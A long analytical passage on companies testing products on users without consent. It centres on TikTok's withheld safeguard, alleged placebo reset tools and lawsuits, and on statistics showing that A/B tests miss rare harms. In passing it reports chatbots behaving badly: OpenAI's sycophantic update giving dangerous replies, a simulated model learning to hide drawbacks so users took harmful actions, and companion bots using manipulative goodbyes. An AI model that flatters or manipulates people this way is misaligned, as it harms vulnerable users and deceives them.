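Chase Nasca lived in Bayport, New York. TikTok's system randomly assigned his account to the control group on January 25, 2022, and he died less than a month later. TikTok compiled its review of his account in March 2023, after Businessweek asked the company about teenagers' safety.

The review covered the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% did break them, and The Record's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* specifies that these were rules against normalizing suicide or self-harm. The document called what he received an "onslaught" and said that the company's strategies for preventing filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

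The two percentages reflect different failures. The safeguard was meant to break up runs of videos like those in the first group, so the holdback is directly relevant to them. The videos in the second group should not have reached anybody. The holdback may have led him to see more of them, but it doesn't explain why TikTok's moderation left them up.

The review also lacks a comparison. Pixel Envy concedes that people with the safeguard probably saw depressing videos too. The holdback made little difference to what Nasca saw if 65% of the videos shown to similar accounts with the safeguard were about such themes, but a great deal if the figure was 20%. Nobody has published that figure, or the equivalent for Nasca's own feed before January 25, which could have shown whether his feed became darker after the assignment.

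### Average effects and a single death

TikTok's test was well designed to answer one question, how much the safeguard changed people's feeds on average. For a user $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the share of potentially harmful videos in their feed if they have the safeguard, and $Y_i(0)$ the share if they don't. The average effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\,\right]$$

Each user has only one feed, so TikTok could not observe both quantities for the same person. But because TikTok assigned users at random, the difference between the two groups' mean shares is a sound estimate of $\tau$. With 15 million people in the smaller group, the estimate's random error would have been very small.

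Even so, this average could have made a useful safeguard look useless, just as the average scores in the chatbot trials could have hidden harm to a few people. If the safeguard cut the share of such videos from 70% to 30% for one user in a thousand and changed nothing for the rest, the average would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. TikTok would also have needed to count the users in each group whose feeds were mostly such videos.

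No results of the test are public, so it is unclear whether TikTok made either comparison. The published extracts from the document mention daily users and core metrics, but they don't give the safeguard's effect on harmful content or on the number of daily users, which the test was supposed to measure.

Results from the whole test would still not show how withholding the safeguard affected any one person. TikTok observed Nasca's feed only without it, so it could not compare that feed with the one he would have had with the safeguard. An average reduction of any size is compatible with a large effect on his feed or with none.

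The link between his feed and his death is even less certain. The recommender system showed him what it predicted he would watch. He may have watched these videos because he was already in distress, the videos may have deepened his distress, or both. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee described him to Bloomberg as a happy boy with no mental health issues, and blamed what the stream of videos "did to this child". The number of videos is consistent with her view but can't prove it.

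Even if TikTok had measured deaths, the test could not have shown whether withholding the safeguard caused a particular person's death. If, to use invented numbers, 10 in every 100,000 users with the safeguard and 11 in every 100,000 without it died by suicide in a year, a control group of 15 million would have 1,650 deaths instead of 1,500. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so it would be strong evidence that withholding the safeguard had led to about 150 deaths, but nobody could tell which of the 1,650 people would have lived with it. If the safeguard caused no deaths itself, each of them would have had, on average, a one in eleven chance of being saved by it. The chance would be higher for someone whose feed looked like Nasca's and close to zero for someone who saw no such videos.

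TikTok would have needed death records to make this comparison, and nothing public suggests that it looked for any. Its review shows that one teenager was exposed to thousands of dark videos while the company was deliberately leaving him without a protection against them. It is not known whether the protection would have worked for him.

### What TikTok's reviewers recommended

According to Stanciuc, the document recommended keeping control groups below 1% of users and limiting them to seven days. Under the seven-day limit, Nasca's time in the control group would have ended around February 1.

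TikTok could have detected a very small effect on daily use with a much smaller control group. The smallest change that a test like this can reliably detect shrinks only with the square root of the control group's size. Suppose half of all users open the app on a given day. With 15 million people in the control group and 135 million outside it, the standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.04 percentage points. With 1.5 million in the control group, the change would have to be about 0.11 points, roughly three times as large, for the same chance of detection.

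The time limit has a bigger drawback. People who slowly tire of a gloomy feed, or of a blander one, may take months to leave, and a week-long test would miss their departure. Companies often use holdbacks specifically to detect such slow effects. But the two limits together would have cut the total time people spent without the safeguard by a factor of about 500, from up to 15 million people for a year to 1.5 million for a week.

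Stanciuc also reports that 1.8 million people were still excluded from the safeguard. That is about 1.2% of 150 million users, slightly above the recommended limit.

### Placebo tests of Algo Refresh

People in the holdback had not asked for the safeguard, and most had probably never heard of it, but New York's newer allegations concern people who asked for help. TikTok's Algo Refresh tool is meant to let users reset their recommendations, perhaps because their feed is full of videos that upset them. The state alleges that TikTok selected thousands of the people who turned on this and similar tools, including teens and children, and gave them versions that did not work. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that these users believed they had activated the tool, but their feeds stayed the same.

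This is a placebo test, also called a ghost experiment, in which a company compares users who get a working feature with users who get one that does nothing. According to the lawsuit, TikTok repeatedly ran such tests of Algo Refresh in 2023 to learn how the tool affected advertising revenue and the time people spent on the site.

A placebo does solve a statistical problem. People who press a button to reset their feed differ from people who don't, perhaps because they are unhappier with what they see, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The company could instead offer the button to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. But if only one user in 100 presses it, the other 99 dilute the effect a hundredfold, and the test needs about 10,000 times as many people as a test of only those who press it. Giving a working button to a random half of those who press, and a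 dummy to the rest, avoids this dilution. It also separates the effect of a new feed from the effect of expecting one.

The method depends on making people believe that a dummy tool works, though, and they may act on that false belief. Someone in a holdback gets less protection than others, but the company has told them nothing false about their feed. Suppose a girl recovering from an eating disorder keeps getting weight-loss videos. If she has no reset button, she may mark videos as "Not interested", ask a parent for help or delete the app. If she presses a dummy button that appears to work, she may think she has dealt with the problem and stop looking for other remedies. When the same videos return, she may conclude that nothing will change her feed.

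The people in a placebo test are also more likely to need the protection. TikTok picked its holdback group from all its users, most of whom would have been fine without the safeguard. Everyone who got a dummy version of Algo Refresh had pressed a button to change what they were seeing. Some were surely just bored, but a larger share of them than of the holdback group would have been trying to escape something harmful.

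New York alleges that users thought they had the real tool. Patients in medical trials may also get a placebo, but researchers tell them so beforehand, and they can refuse.

The lawsuit quotes an internal chat in which a product manager for digital well-being objected that Algo Refresh was "about algorithm transparency and control", and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". The same manager warned that users might find the test misleading. If the quotation is accurate, TikTok went ahead despite these objections.

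New York also alleges that TikTok told users the working version would reset their recommendations, when the change was only temporary. If so, people in both groups had a mistaken idea of what they had turned on, though only the control group got nothing.

There is less evidence for the placebo tests than for the holdback. The public knows about them through one party to a lawsuit, which chose what to quote from the internal chat. News reports on the complaint don't mention any particular user whom these tests hurt or give the results. The harm is an inference from what the tool was for and who would have used it.

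### TikTok's defense

TikTok has defended its testing as routine. In October 2026, it said, "Like most companies, we regularly test new products and features". It said it did this to check the user's experience and understand how features work in practice. For the Businessweek story in August, it said that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and that it kept investing in detection systems and in teams that remove rule-breaking videos.

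New York alleges in its amended complaint that people in these tests got "an experience that TikTok has made less safe by design". TikTok confirmed that its tests may include "a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience", according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). The company denied that this made the platform less safe for those users and has broadly denied New York's other allegations.

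The word "original" matters to this argument because, if the old feed is the baseline, people in the control group lost nothing and 90% of users gained something. Without a control group for comparison, TikTok might also have unknowingly kept a safeguard that did nothing or made some people's feeds worse.

But the argument works only if the control group kept a feed it already had, and Carville's account suggests that TikTok may have turned the safeguard off. The argument also fits awkwardly with another defense. Pixel Envy notes that social media companies accused of building dangerous products point to the safety features they have introduced. If the safeguard protected people, the 15 million users without it were less safe than everyone else. If it made no difference, the control group lost nothing, but the safeguard is then weak evidence that TikTok cares for its users. TikTok could reply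 that it did not yet know whether the safeguard worked, which is the idea of equipoise in medical ethics (discussed in the section on testing without consent). The published reason for the holdback gives this reply little support, because it concerns daily use rather than that uncertainty.

TikTok's defense is weakest for the placebo tests. People who pressed Algo Refresh and got a dummy version had asked TikTok to change their feeds and thought that it had. They continued to receive the original experience only in the sense that their feeds stayed the same. The company's general statements about product testing don't explain why it let these people believe their feeds had changed.

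### The senators' questions

On August 19, 2026, Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, wrote to Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive, and Adam Presser, who runs its US joint venture. They called the decision to withhold the safeguard "depraved" (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). They accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature works, but objected that TikTok seemed more interested in how much safety would reduce engagement.

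The senators asked 13 questions and wanted answers by September 1. Answers to several of them would fill the gaps in the public record. In the first question, the senators asked for the dates and design of each experiment, the size of each group, the number of minors by age and every metric TikTok had used. In the ninth, they asked for the complete results, including any differences between users with and without the safeguard. They also asked for the full March 2023 document, its drafts and its underlying data.

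Other questions concerned what TikTok knew and who was responsible. The senators wanted the name of everyone who had approved the holdback or known about it, an explanation for including minors, and any risk assessment from before the test. They asked what evidence of harm TikTok had when the test started, and how far work on the safeguard had progressed by the hearing in October 2021. They also asked when the two executives had first learned of the experiments. Chew had testified to Congress in March 2023, within weeks of the document's creation. Asked by a congressman about Nasca, he replied that the company took such issues "very seriously". The public record doesn't show whether he knew about the holdback at the time.

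The remaining questions went beyond this case. They covered whether TikTok had ever dropped or weakened a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, which other protections it had withheld from a control group since 2019, how many people it had left without a protection since 2021, and whether it was still running such tests on minors.

TikTok did not comment on the letter when Carville asked, and it does not appear to have replied publicly. Blumenthal was still demanding answers on September 2, the day after the deadline (Roman, 2026, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features*). After the 2021 hearing, the senators had requested TikTok's research on teenagers' mental health, and they say the company sent screenshots of its website and publicly available third-party reports. They presented the new case as a reason to pass their Kids Online Safety Act, which the section on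 the law covers.

### The lawsuits

New York's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024, as did 13 others, and in May 2025 Judge Anar Rathod Patel refused to dismiss the state's case. *TikTok's Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) calls her decision a precedent for the other cases. The original complaint accused TikTok of addictive design and of misleading New Yorkers about how safe the app was for young people. The state added the claims about experiments at the end of August 2026, and they became public on October 7, after a judge ordered them unsealed.

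New York relies on consumer protection law. It seeks the profits from advertisements aimed at teenagers and younger children in the state, and up to $5,000 for each violation, according to the judge's summary in *People v TikTok Inc* (Patel, 2026), a March decision on which records TikTok must hand over. These claims depend largely on what TikTok told the public, so the state may not have to prove that the holdback caused a death. The alleged placebo tests suit such a case well because the tool itself gave users a false impression.

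Patel also ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to produce financial records. New York alleges that ByteDance can approve or block TikTok's safety features. If so, ByteDance may have had a part in the decision to withhold the safeguard, but the published extracts from the document don't identify who made that decision.

More than two dozen states have brought similar cases. Alabama's was the first with a trial date, and TikTok settled it in September 2026. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* reported a payment of at least $100 million. Keller (2026) writes in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that TikTok will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. TikTok also agreed to change how the app works for teenagers in Alabama. Keller considers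 these commitments weak compared with those in Meta's settlement with most of the states a month earlier.

The bonus gives Alabama a reason to want other states to settle, and each settlement makes it less likely that a court will examine the experiments in public. New York's case was still pending in October. Stanciuc reported in August that a court had dismissed the Nasca case against TikTok and that an appeal was pending.

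## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the five cases. Facebook and TikTok each ran several tests, so it covers only the best-documented one from each company.

| Case | Who bore the risk | What was measured | What users had been told | Documented harm | What ended the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contagion study, 2012 | Users whose feeds hid emotional posts, about half of 689,003 | Emotional words in users' own posts | A general data policy that did not mention research | Slightly gloomier posts in one group; no direct measure of mood | Planned end after a week |
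| Koko's GPT-3 test, 2022 | About 4,000 people seeking emotional support | Recipients' ratings and response times | That Koko Bot had helped to write the reply, but not that this was an experiment | None | Koko withdrew the feature after a few days |
| OpenAI's April 2025 update | An unknown number of users in the test, then about 500 million a week | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and use, including daily return | No known notice of the test | Dangerous replies; no injury tied to this version | Release to everyone, reversed within days after complaints |
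| Chai's reward models, 2023 | Users who got the new versions, in groups of at least 10,000 in the longer tests | Conversation length, retention, requests for a different reply and star ratings | Unclear | None; no measure of wellbeing | Planned end, after 30 days in the longer tests |
| TikTok's holdback, from 2021 | About 15 million users without the safeguard, including minors | Daily users and other "core metrics" | That TikTok was testing a safeguard, but not that some users would go without it | One teenager's heavy exposure to dark videos before his suicide; any effect of the holdback is unproven | Unknown; it ran for up to a year |

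Little harm is documented in any of the five cases, partly because hardly anyone looked for it. Nothing public suggests that any of these tests was stopped because of measured harm.

### What the metrics left out

Koko, OpenAI, Chai and TikTok all measured how much people used a product or how much they liked it. Facebook's contagion study came closer to measuring how people felt, but inferred it from the words they posted. Software records use and approval automatically, but finding out whether a product helped someone usually means asking them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) notes that platforms collect extensive data on what users do but have little or none on how much they benefit. After the April update, OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail.

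No public account shows that any of the five organizations compared results separately for the people at greatest risk. Koko directed some users to crisis lines, but TikTok did not exclude minors from its test. A former leader of TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. He worked there during the test but did not know about it.

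Who is at risk depends on the product. In OpenAI's research on emotional use of ChatGPT, people who tended to get attached in relationships, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. A flattering chatbot may be most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who could make up 5% to 15% of the population, according to studies cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A company may not know which users these are. In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

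The warnings came instead from users, staff and journalists. In March 2025, people wrote to Sam Altman about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, a month before OpenAI's testers thought the new version felt off. Koko's staff read the replies and noticed that they were formulaic. TikTok reviewed Chase Nasca's account only after journalists had asked about teenagers' safety.

This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public. When a metric shows that a variant is harmful, the company can drop the variant without telling anyone outside. The five cases therefore show how metrics can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

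### A hypothetical test that misses a rare harm

A team that measures the right outcome can still miss a harm if it is rare. The hypothetical example below starts from the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a crisis involving psychosis or mania.

Suppose a new variant of a chatbot raises that share by a fifth, to 0.084%. It also raises the share of users who come back on a given day from 50% to 51%. A team tests the variant for a week against the existing version. The standard formula for the number of users it needs in each group is

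$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share in the control group and $p_2$ the share in the group with the new variant. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

For daily return, the formula gives about 39,000 users per group. For crises it gives about 616,000, or 16 times as many.

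Suppose the team puts 100,000 users in each group. On average, 70 people in the control group and 84 in the other group will show signs of a crisis. But chance alone typically makes the gap between two such counts vary by about 12, so the gap would have to reach about 25 to be statistically significant. That would happen only about one time in five, while the rise in daily return would be significant more than 99 times in 100.

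The team would therefore probably see a clear gain and no sign of harm. If the company then released the variant to 500 million weekly users, the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in April 2025, about 70,000 more people would be in crisis each week.

The crises would be even harder to count in practice because, as OpenAI explains, a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of unsafe conversations also flags some harmless ones. If half the flagged users in the control group had been flagged by mistake, and the variant raised real cases by a fifth without changing the number of false alarms, the flagged share would rise from 0.07% to 0.077%. The test would then need about 2.4 million users per group. More common signs are easier to track. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and detecting a rise of a fifth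 in that share would take about 287,000 users per group.

A company as big as OpenAI could easily find 616,000 users for each group, though most companies could not. But a test that large would put about 86 more people in crisis during the week. If a smaller test shows no significant rise in crises, that is weak evidence of safety, because it would usually show none even if the harm were real.

### Averages that hide a minority

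A company could measure wellbeing directly and still be misled by the average. If 95 of every 100 users rate their week one point higher on a 100-point scale with the new version of a companion chatbot, and the other five rate theirs ten points lower, the average rises by 0.45 points, which a large enough test would detect as an improvement.

When a test measures engagement, the harm itself can raise the average. Suppose 99 of 100 people spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot and one spends an hour. If a new variant draws that one person into spending five hours a day and changes nothing for the others, the average time rises by 23%. A team that saw only this figure might conclude that the chatbot had become more appealing to everyone.

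Williams and colleagues built a simulated therapist that gave harmful encouragement to only 2% of its users. That harm would have been just as hard to spot from the therapist's average rating.

### Harm that builds up after the test

Some harms appear only after the test has ended. Someone who stops taking medication after a chatbot praises the idea might relapse a month later. A one-week test would record only a pleasant conversation, a thumbs-up and perhaps several return visits.

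Williams and colleagues simulated a version of this problem. Users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic. Still, real ratings have the same weakness if users give them before experiencing the consequences.

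Early results can also exaggerate a variant's appeal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement within a month, but people still grew attached to them. A test that stopped after the first session would have measured the appeal at its peak and probably missed most of the attachment.

### What people choose and what they want

A longer test won't help if people keep doing something they would rather not do. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who finds that a guest has emptied the bowl can't tell whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

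Their mathematical model represents each user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the person really wants.

Suppose the user is watching a series of videos. After each one, there is a probability $q$ that System 2 still wants another. There is also a probability $p$ that the video hooks System 1, in which case the user watches the next one whether or not System 2 wants to. The researchers call $p$ the content's "moreishness". Let $\bar{v}$ be the average value of a video to System 2 while its interest lasts, and $W$ the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. If the person opens the app at all, the expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are

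$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each equation, the term with $q$ covers the videos the person wants to watch, and the term with $p$ covers those they watch after they have had enough.

Some invented numbers show the problem. Let $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, and suppose that at first nothing hooks System 1, so $p = 0$. The average session is 10 videos long and the benefit is 5. The company then tests two changes:

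| Version | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Existing feed | 10 videos | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer ($q$ rises to about 0.93) | 14 videos | 7 |
| Videos are more moreish ($p$ rises to 0.8) | 14 videos | 1 |

An A/B test that measured session length would score the two changes equally, although one helps users and the other takes away most of what they gain.

Measuring return visits would not give much warning either. In the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app and keeps opening it while the expected benefit is positive. If the company makes the videos even more moreish, sessions lengthen to 15 videos, where the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to the way people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Real people would reach their limits at different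 times, so a large test might detect some of them leaving, but only after the app had stopped benefiting them.

The model allows for engagement that benefits users. Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, in which case session length and benefit can rise together up to a point. A higher $\bar{v}$ makes people better off without lengthening their sessions. A similar effect may explain why one of Chai's reward models raised retention but hardly lengthened conversations.

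The model fits De Freitas and colleagues' finding that manipulative goodbyes kept people talking when they wanted to leave, but it makes generous assumptions, such as that people accurately predict how much they will get out of a visit. Even so, it shows that a company that cares only about its users' welfare can still serve them badly if it assumes that whatever they do is what they want.

### New risk or withheld protection

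Whether a test harms someone depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. Tappin makes this point in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* with a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment. Its users improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, so Therabot's benefit might have looked smaller in a comparison with another treatment.

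For people who got OpenAI's sycophantic variant, the baseline is the existing model, which they would have had without the test, so the test exposed them to any extra risk from the new one. For TikTok's control group, the baseline could be either the old feed or the safer feed that 90% of users had.

Medical practice suggests giving the control group the safer feed. Tappin explains that researchers test new drugs against the existing standard of care because patients would typically get that otherwise. Once TikTok had given the safeguard to nine users in ten, the safeguard had arguably become the standard, and the control group was getting less than that.

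If TikTok had first tried the safeguard on 10% of users, probably few people would have objected, even though 90% would have gone without it. The case against the holdback therefore depends less on how many people went without the safeguard than on what TikTok already knew about it and how easily TikTok could have provided it.

### Silence or deception

Most of these organizations said too little or nothing about their tests, but did not tell participants anything clearly false. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Koko's notice was true but incomplete.

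The placebo tests that New York alleges are different, because someone who believes a dummy tool is working may stop looking for other help.

A company can also mislead people without running a test. Two senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026) that disclosures in a Kentucky lawsuit indicated that TikTok executives knew certain safety tools were ineffective but saw them as useful talking points. If so, everyone who relied on those tools was in much the same position as a placebo group.

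A company that does not disclose a test can also keep lawmakers from asking the right questions. In May 2023, two months after reviewing Nasca's account, TikTok told Congress in writing that it did not believe its platform had caused any users to kill themselves. The Next Web reports that the written answers did not mention the holdback.

### Harm during the test or after release

In the hypothetical chatbot test, the new variant put about 14 more people in crisis during a week with 100,000 users in each group. After release, it put 70,000 more in crisis every week. Most of the danger in testing a risky variant therefore comes from releasing it by mistake, and what the test measures matters more than how many people are in it. This applies to OpenAI's April update and to any variant that Chai released because it kept people talking. Koko withdrew its feature after a few days, so any harm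 happened during the test.

In a holdback, the people without the safeguard bear the risk until the test ends and they get it, so the size of the control group and the length of the test matter most. But a holdback can also lead to a bad decision. If TikTok had dropped the safeguard because it reduced daily use, the other 135 million US users would have lost it too.

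## Whether it is wrong to test on people without asking them

Hardly anyone in the five cases had agreed to be in an experiment. Critics think this was wrong even where nobody was hurt. Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who defended Facebook's contagion study, gave the best-known reply, which starts from what companies do when they aren't running tests.

### Meyer's defense

When Facebook launched, it changed how people shared their feelings with friends, and nobody knew how that would affect their moods. Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued in a New York Times op-ed that companies "experiment" on people in this way whenever they introduce something without knowing its consequences (quoted in Collins, 2015, *Please experiment on us*). Few people object to that, but many object when a company gives a new version to half its users and compares the two halves. Meyer (2015), in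 *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, considers this reaction a mistake and calls it the "A/B illusion".

Suppose a company may give everyone version A, or everyone version B, on a hunch and without asking. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the average harm each version would do to a user. If the company has no idea which is worse and simply guesses, each user faces an expected harm of

$$\frac{h_A + h_B}{2}$$

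If a company assigns each user a version by coin toss, the expected harm is the same as if it guessed which version was better and gave that one to everyone. But the company can then compare the groups and move everyone to the better version, while it would learn nothing from a guess.

Guesses about which version of a product will work better are often wrong. The education company Pearson once tested software that encouraged students as they worked on problems. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, according to *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019). Without the test, Pearson might well have given everyone the encouraging version. Meyer said in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that people who run companies and hospitals have no talent for "magically knowing in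 advance what does and doesn't work".

Asking people first can ruin the result of a test. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) imagines a chief executive who wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. If she announced that she was sending two versions of the letter, and why, the announcement would change how much employees saved.

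Meyer limits this defense to low-risk tests that study how a product affects the people who use it, rather than some unrelated question or a way to "extract rent" from them. Secrecy must also be necessary for a valid result, not just convenient. She favors having a group review the test beforehand and debriefing participants, which means telling them about it afterwards. In an article she co-wrote for *Nature*, she defended the contagion study but said that the researchers should have done both. No public evidence shows that any of the five organizations got approval for its test from an independent ethics board or debriefed the participants.

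### What people object to

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to test whether the A/B illusion exists. Each person read about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study's scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Some participants read that all the doctors would have the steps printed on their ID badges, others that every treatment room would have a poster, and others that the director would run an experiment to compare the two. The average rating was 3.9 for the badges, 4.4 for the posters and 2.7 for the experiment. Health care workers reacted much as the public did.

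None of the descriptions mentioned asking patients for consent. In the four studies whose comments the team analyzed, 18% of people who read about the experiment complained that patients had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy for everyone made the same complaint.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In six studies of corporate experiments, people found an experiment at least as acceptable as the worst policy in it. If they accepted all the policies, they accepted the experiment too, even when it involved deception or participants had not consented. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example that people don't mind an employer testing payments to staff who go to the gym, but object to it testing fines for staff who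 don't, because they dislike the fines.

The same three researchers think a statistical effect explains many of Meyer's results. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts, chosen at random. If 30% can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the random choice, although randomness doesn't bother any of them. The percentages of people who objected in seven of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios fit this explanation well:

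| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A plus B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

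The sum of the shares who objected to each policy is the most the dessert effect could produce, and it would reach that only if nobody objected to both. The share who objected to the experiment exceeds this sum only once, and only slightly. Dietvorst and colleagues used the full ratings to estimate how each person would have scored both policies. On average, the experiments scored 3.48 and people's less favored policy scored 3.44.

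They did not reanalyze the hospital scenario, but they criticized its design. The director could have used badges and posters together, so the experiment seems to deny some patients a possibly life-saving reminder for no stated reason.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three.

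In 2023, Mazar and colleagues reproduced the original experiment-aversion effect but did not find it consistently in six variations. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) objects that the variations changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. Some people seem to dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the wording.

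These surveys can't settle whether unannounced tests are wrong, since people can object to acceptable tests or accept wrong ones. The scenarios are also milder than the five cases. The hospital director wants to save lives, whereas TikTok wanted to know how a safeguard would affect daily use. Simonsohn thinks Facebook's contagion study angered people because of its worst condition. He told Esade that users disliked being shown sad posts, and would have objected even more if Facebook had done it to everyone.

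### The case against

Consent lets people decide whether to take a risk so that others can learn. If nobody asks, even someone who would gladly have joined a test loses that decision. Polonioli and colleagues base their objection on autonomy, the capacity to live by one's own reasons without manipulation. They think informed consent should be a priority when a test changes the algorithms behind a product, because users can't inspect a new ranking system the way they can notice a new button. A chatbot's new weights are just as hard for users to inspect.

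Meyer answers that users have no more say when a company changes the product for everyone, so if the lack of consent makes the test wrong, it should make the release wrong too.

But people can protect themselves better when a version is released publicly. OpenAI's flattering update lasted only days once users could compare replies, which people in the earlier A/B test could not do. The coin toss in Meyer's argument adds no risk, but secrecy can make the same version more dangerous because people don't hear other users' warnings.

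Some critics object to a test because of its purpose. The law professor James Grimmelmann argues in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) that scientific experiments on users without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. The journalist Katy Waldman quoted him as saying that exposing people to something that changes their psychological state "would require informed consent".

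Selinger (2014), in *How to Stop Facebook From Making Us Pawns in Its Corporate Agenda*, adds that the contagion study made "involuntary accomplices" of people who weren't its subjects, because Facebook used posts they had written for their friends to influence those friends' moods. Asking only the readers for consent would not have solved that problem.

The technology researcher danah boyd doubts that experiments are the real problem. In Social Media Collective's *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (2014), she rejects the idea that people were upset by the Facebook experiment because research differs from marketing. News outlets and advertisers play on emotions all the time. A passage from her post in *Danah Boyd on algorithms and emotional manipulation* argues that people tolerate this until researchers admit to it. Her later essay *Untangling research and practice* attributes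 the anger to growing discomfort with "big data" and calls for an ethics that treats corporate practice and research alike.

Others emphasize unequal power. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014) attributes the controversy mainly to the asymmetry between scientists and their subjects rather than to the study's effects. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote in a tweet that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of people, and that without notice nobody can tell those tests from the acceptable ones.

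Meyer does not defend tests meant to exploit users. For other tests, she argues that a company has power over its users whether or not it experiments, and that a test can at least show how that power affects them. She distinguishes product tests from notorious medical experiments such as Tuskegee, where doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. Those men could expect no benefit from the results, whereas people in a product test may benefit because they keep using the product. Meyer (2019) wrote in slides for a talk that organizations with captive audiences often have a duty to experiment.

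This reply works only if the knowledge benefits users. Meyer accepts that a company that keeps an existing practice after a test run without users' consent may have to publish important results, so that people can decide whether to keep using the product. TikTok has published nothing about the results of its holdback. People who don't know about a test have no reason to consider leaving, and those who learn the results can act on them only if they are free to leave, which they may not be if all their friends are on one network or they have grown attached to a companion chatbot.

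Polonioli and colleagues want companies to screen vulnerable people out of tests, as medical researchers do. But the company may then release the winning version to those same people without knowing how it affects them. Meyer points out that women and AIDS patients demanded to be included in medical research because they wanted its benefits. A chatbot company may be able to address this by studying vulnerable people separately, with their consent, before releasing a risky version to them.

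### Whether the defense fits the five cases

Meyer's argument assumes that a company could acceptably give either version to everyone and that it doesn't know which is better. Kohavi (2023) defends testing on similar grounds in *Can I A/B Test That?*, writing that people who run websites and apps rarely propose ideas that could do serious harm. That may be true of most websites, but a chatbot's developers can easily propose such an idea by accident, as OpenAI did.

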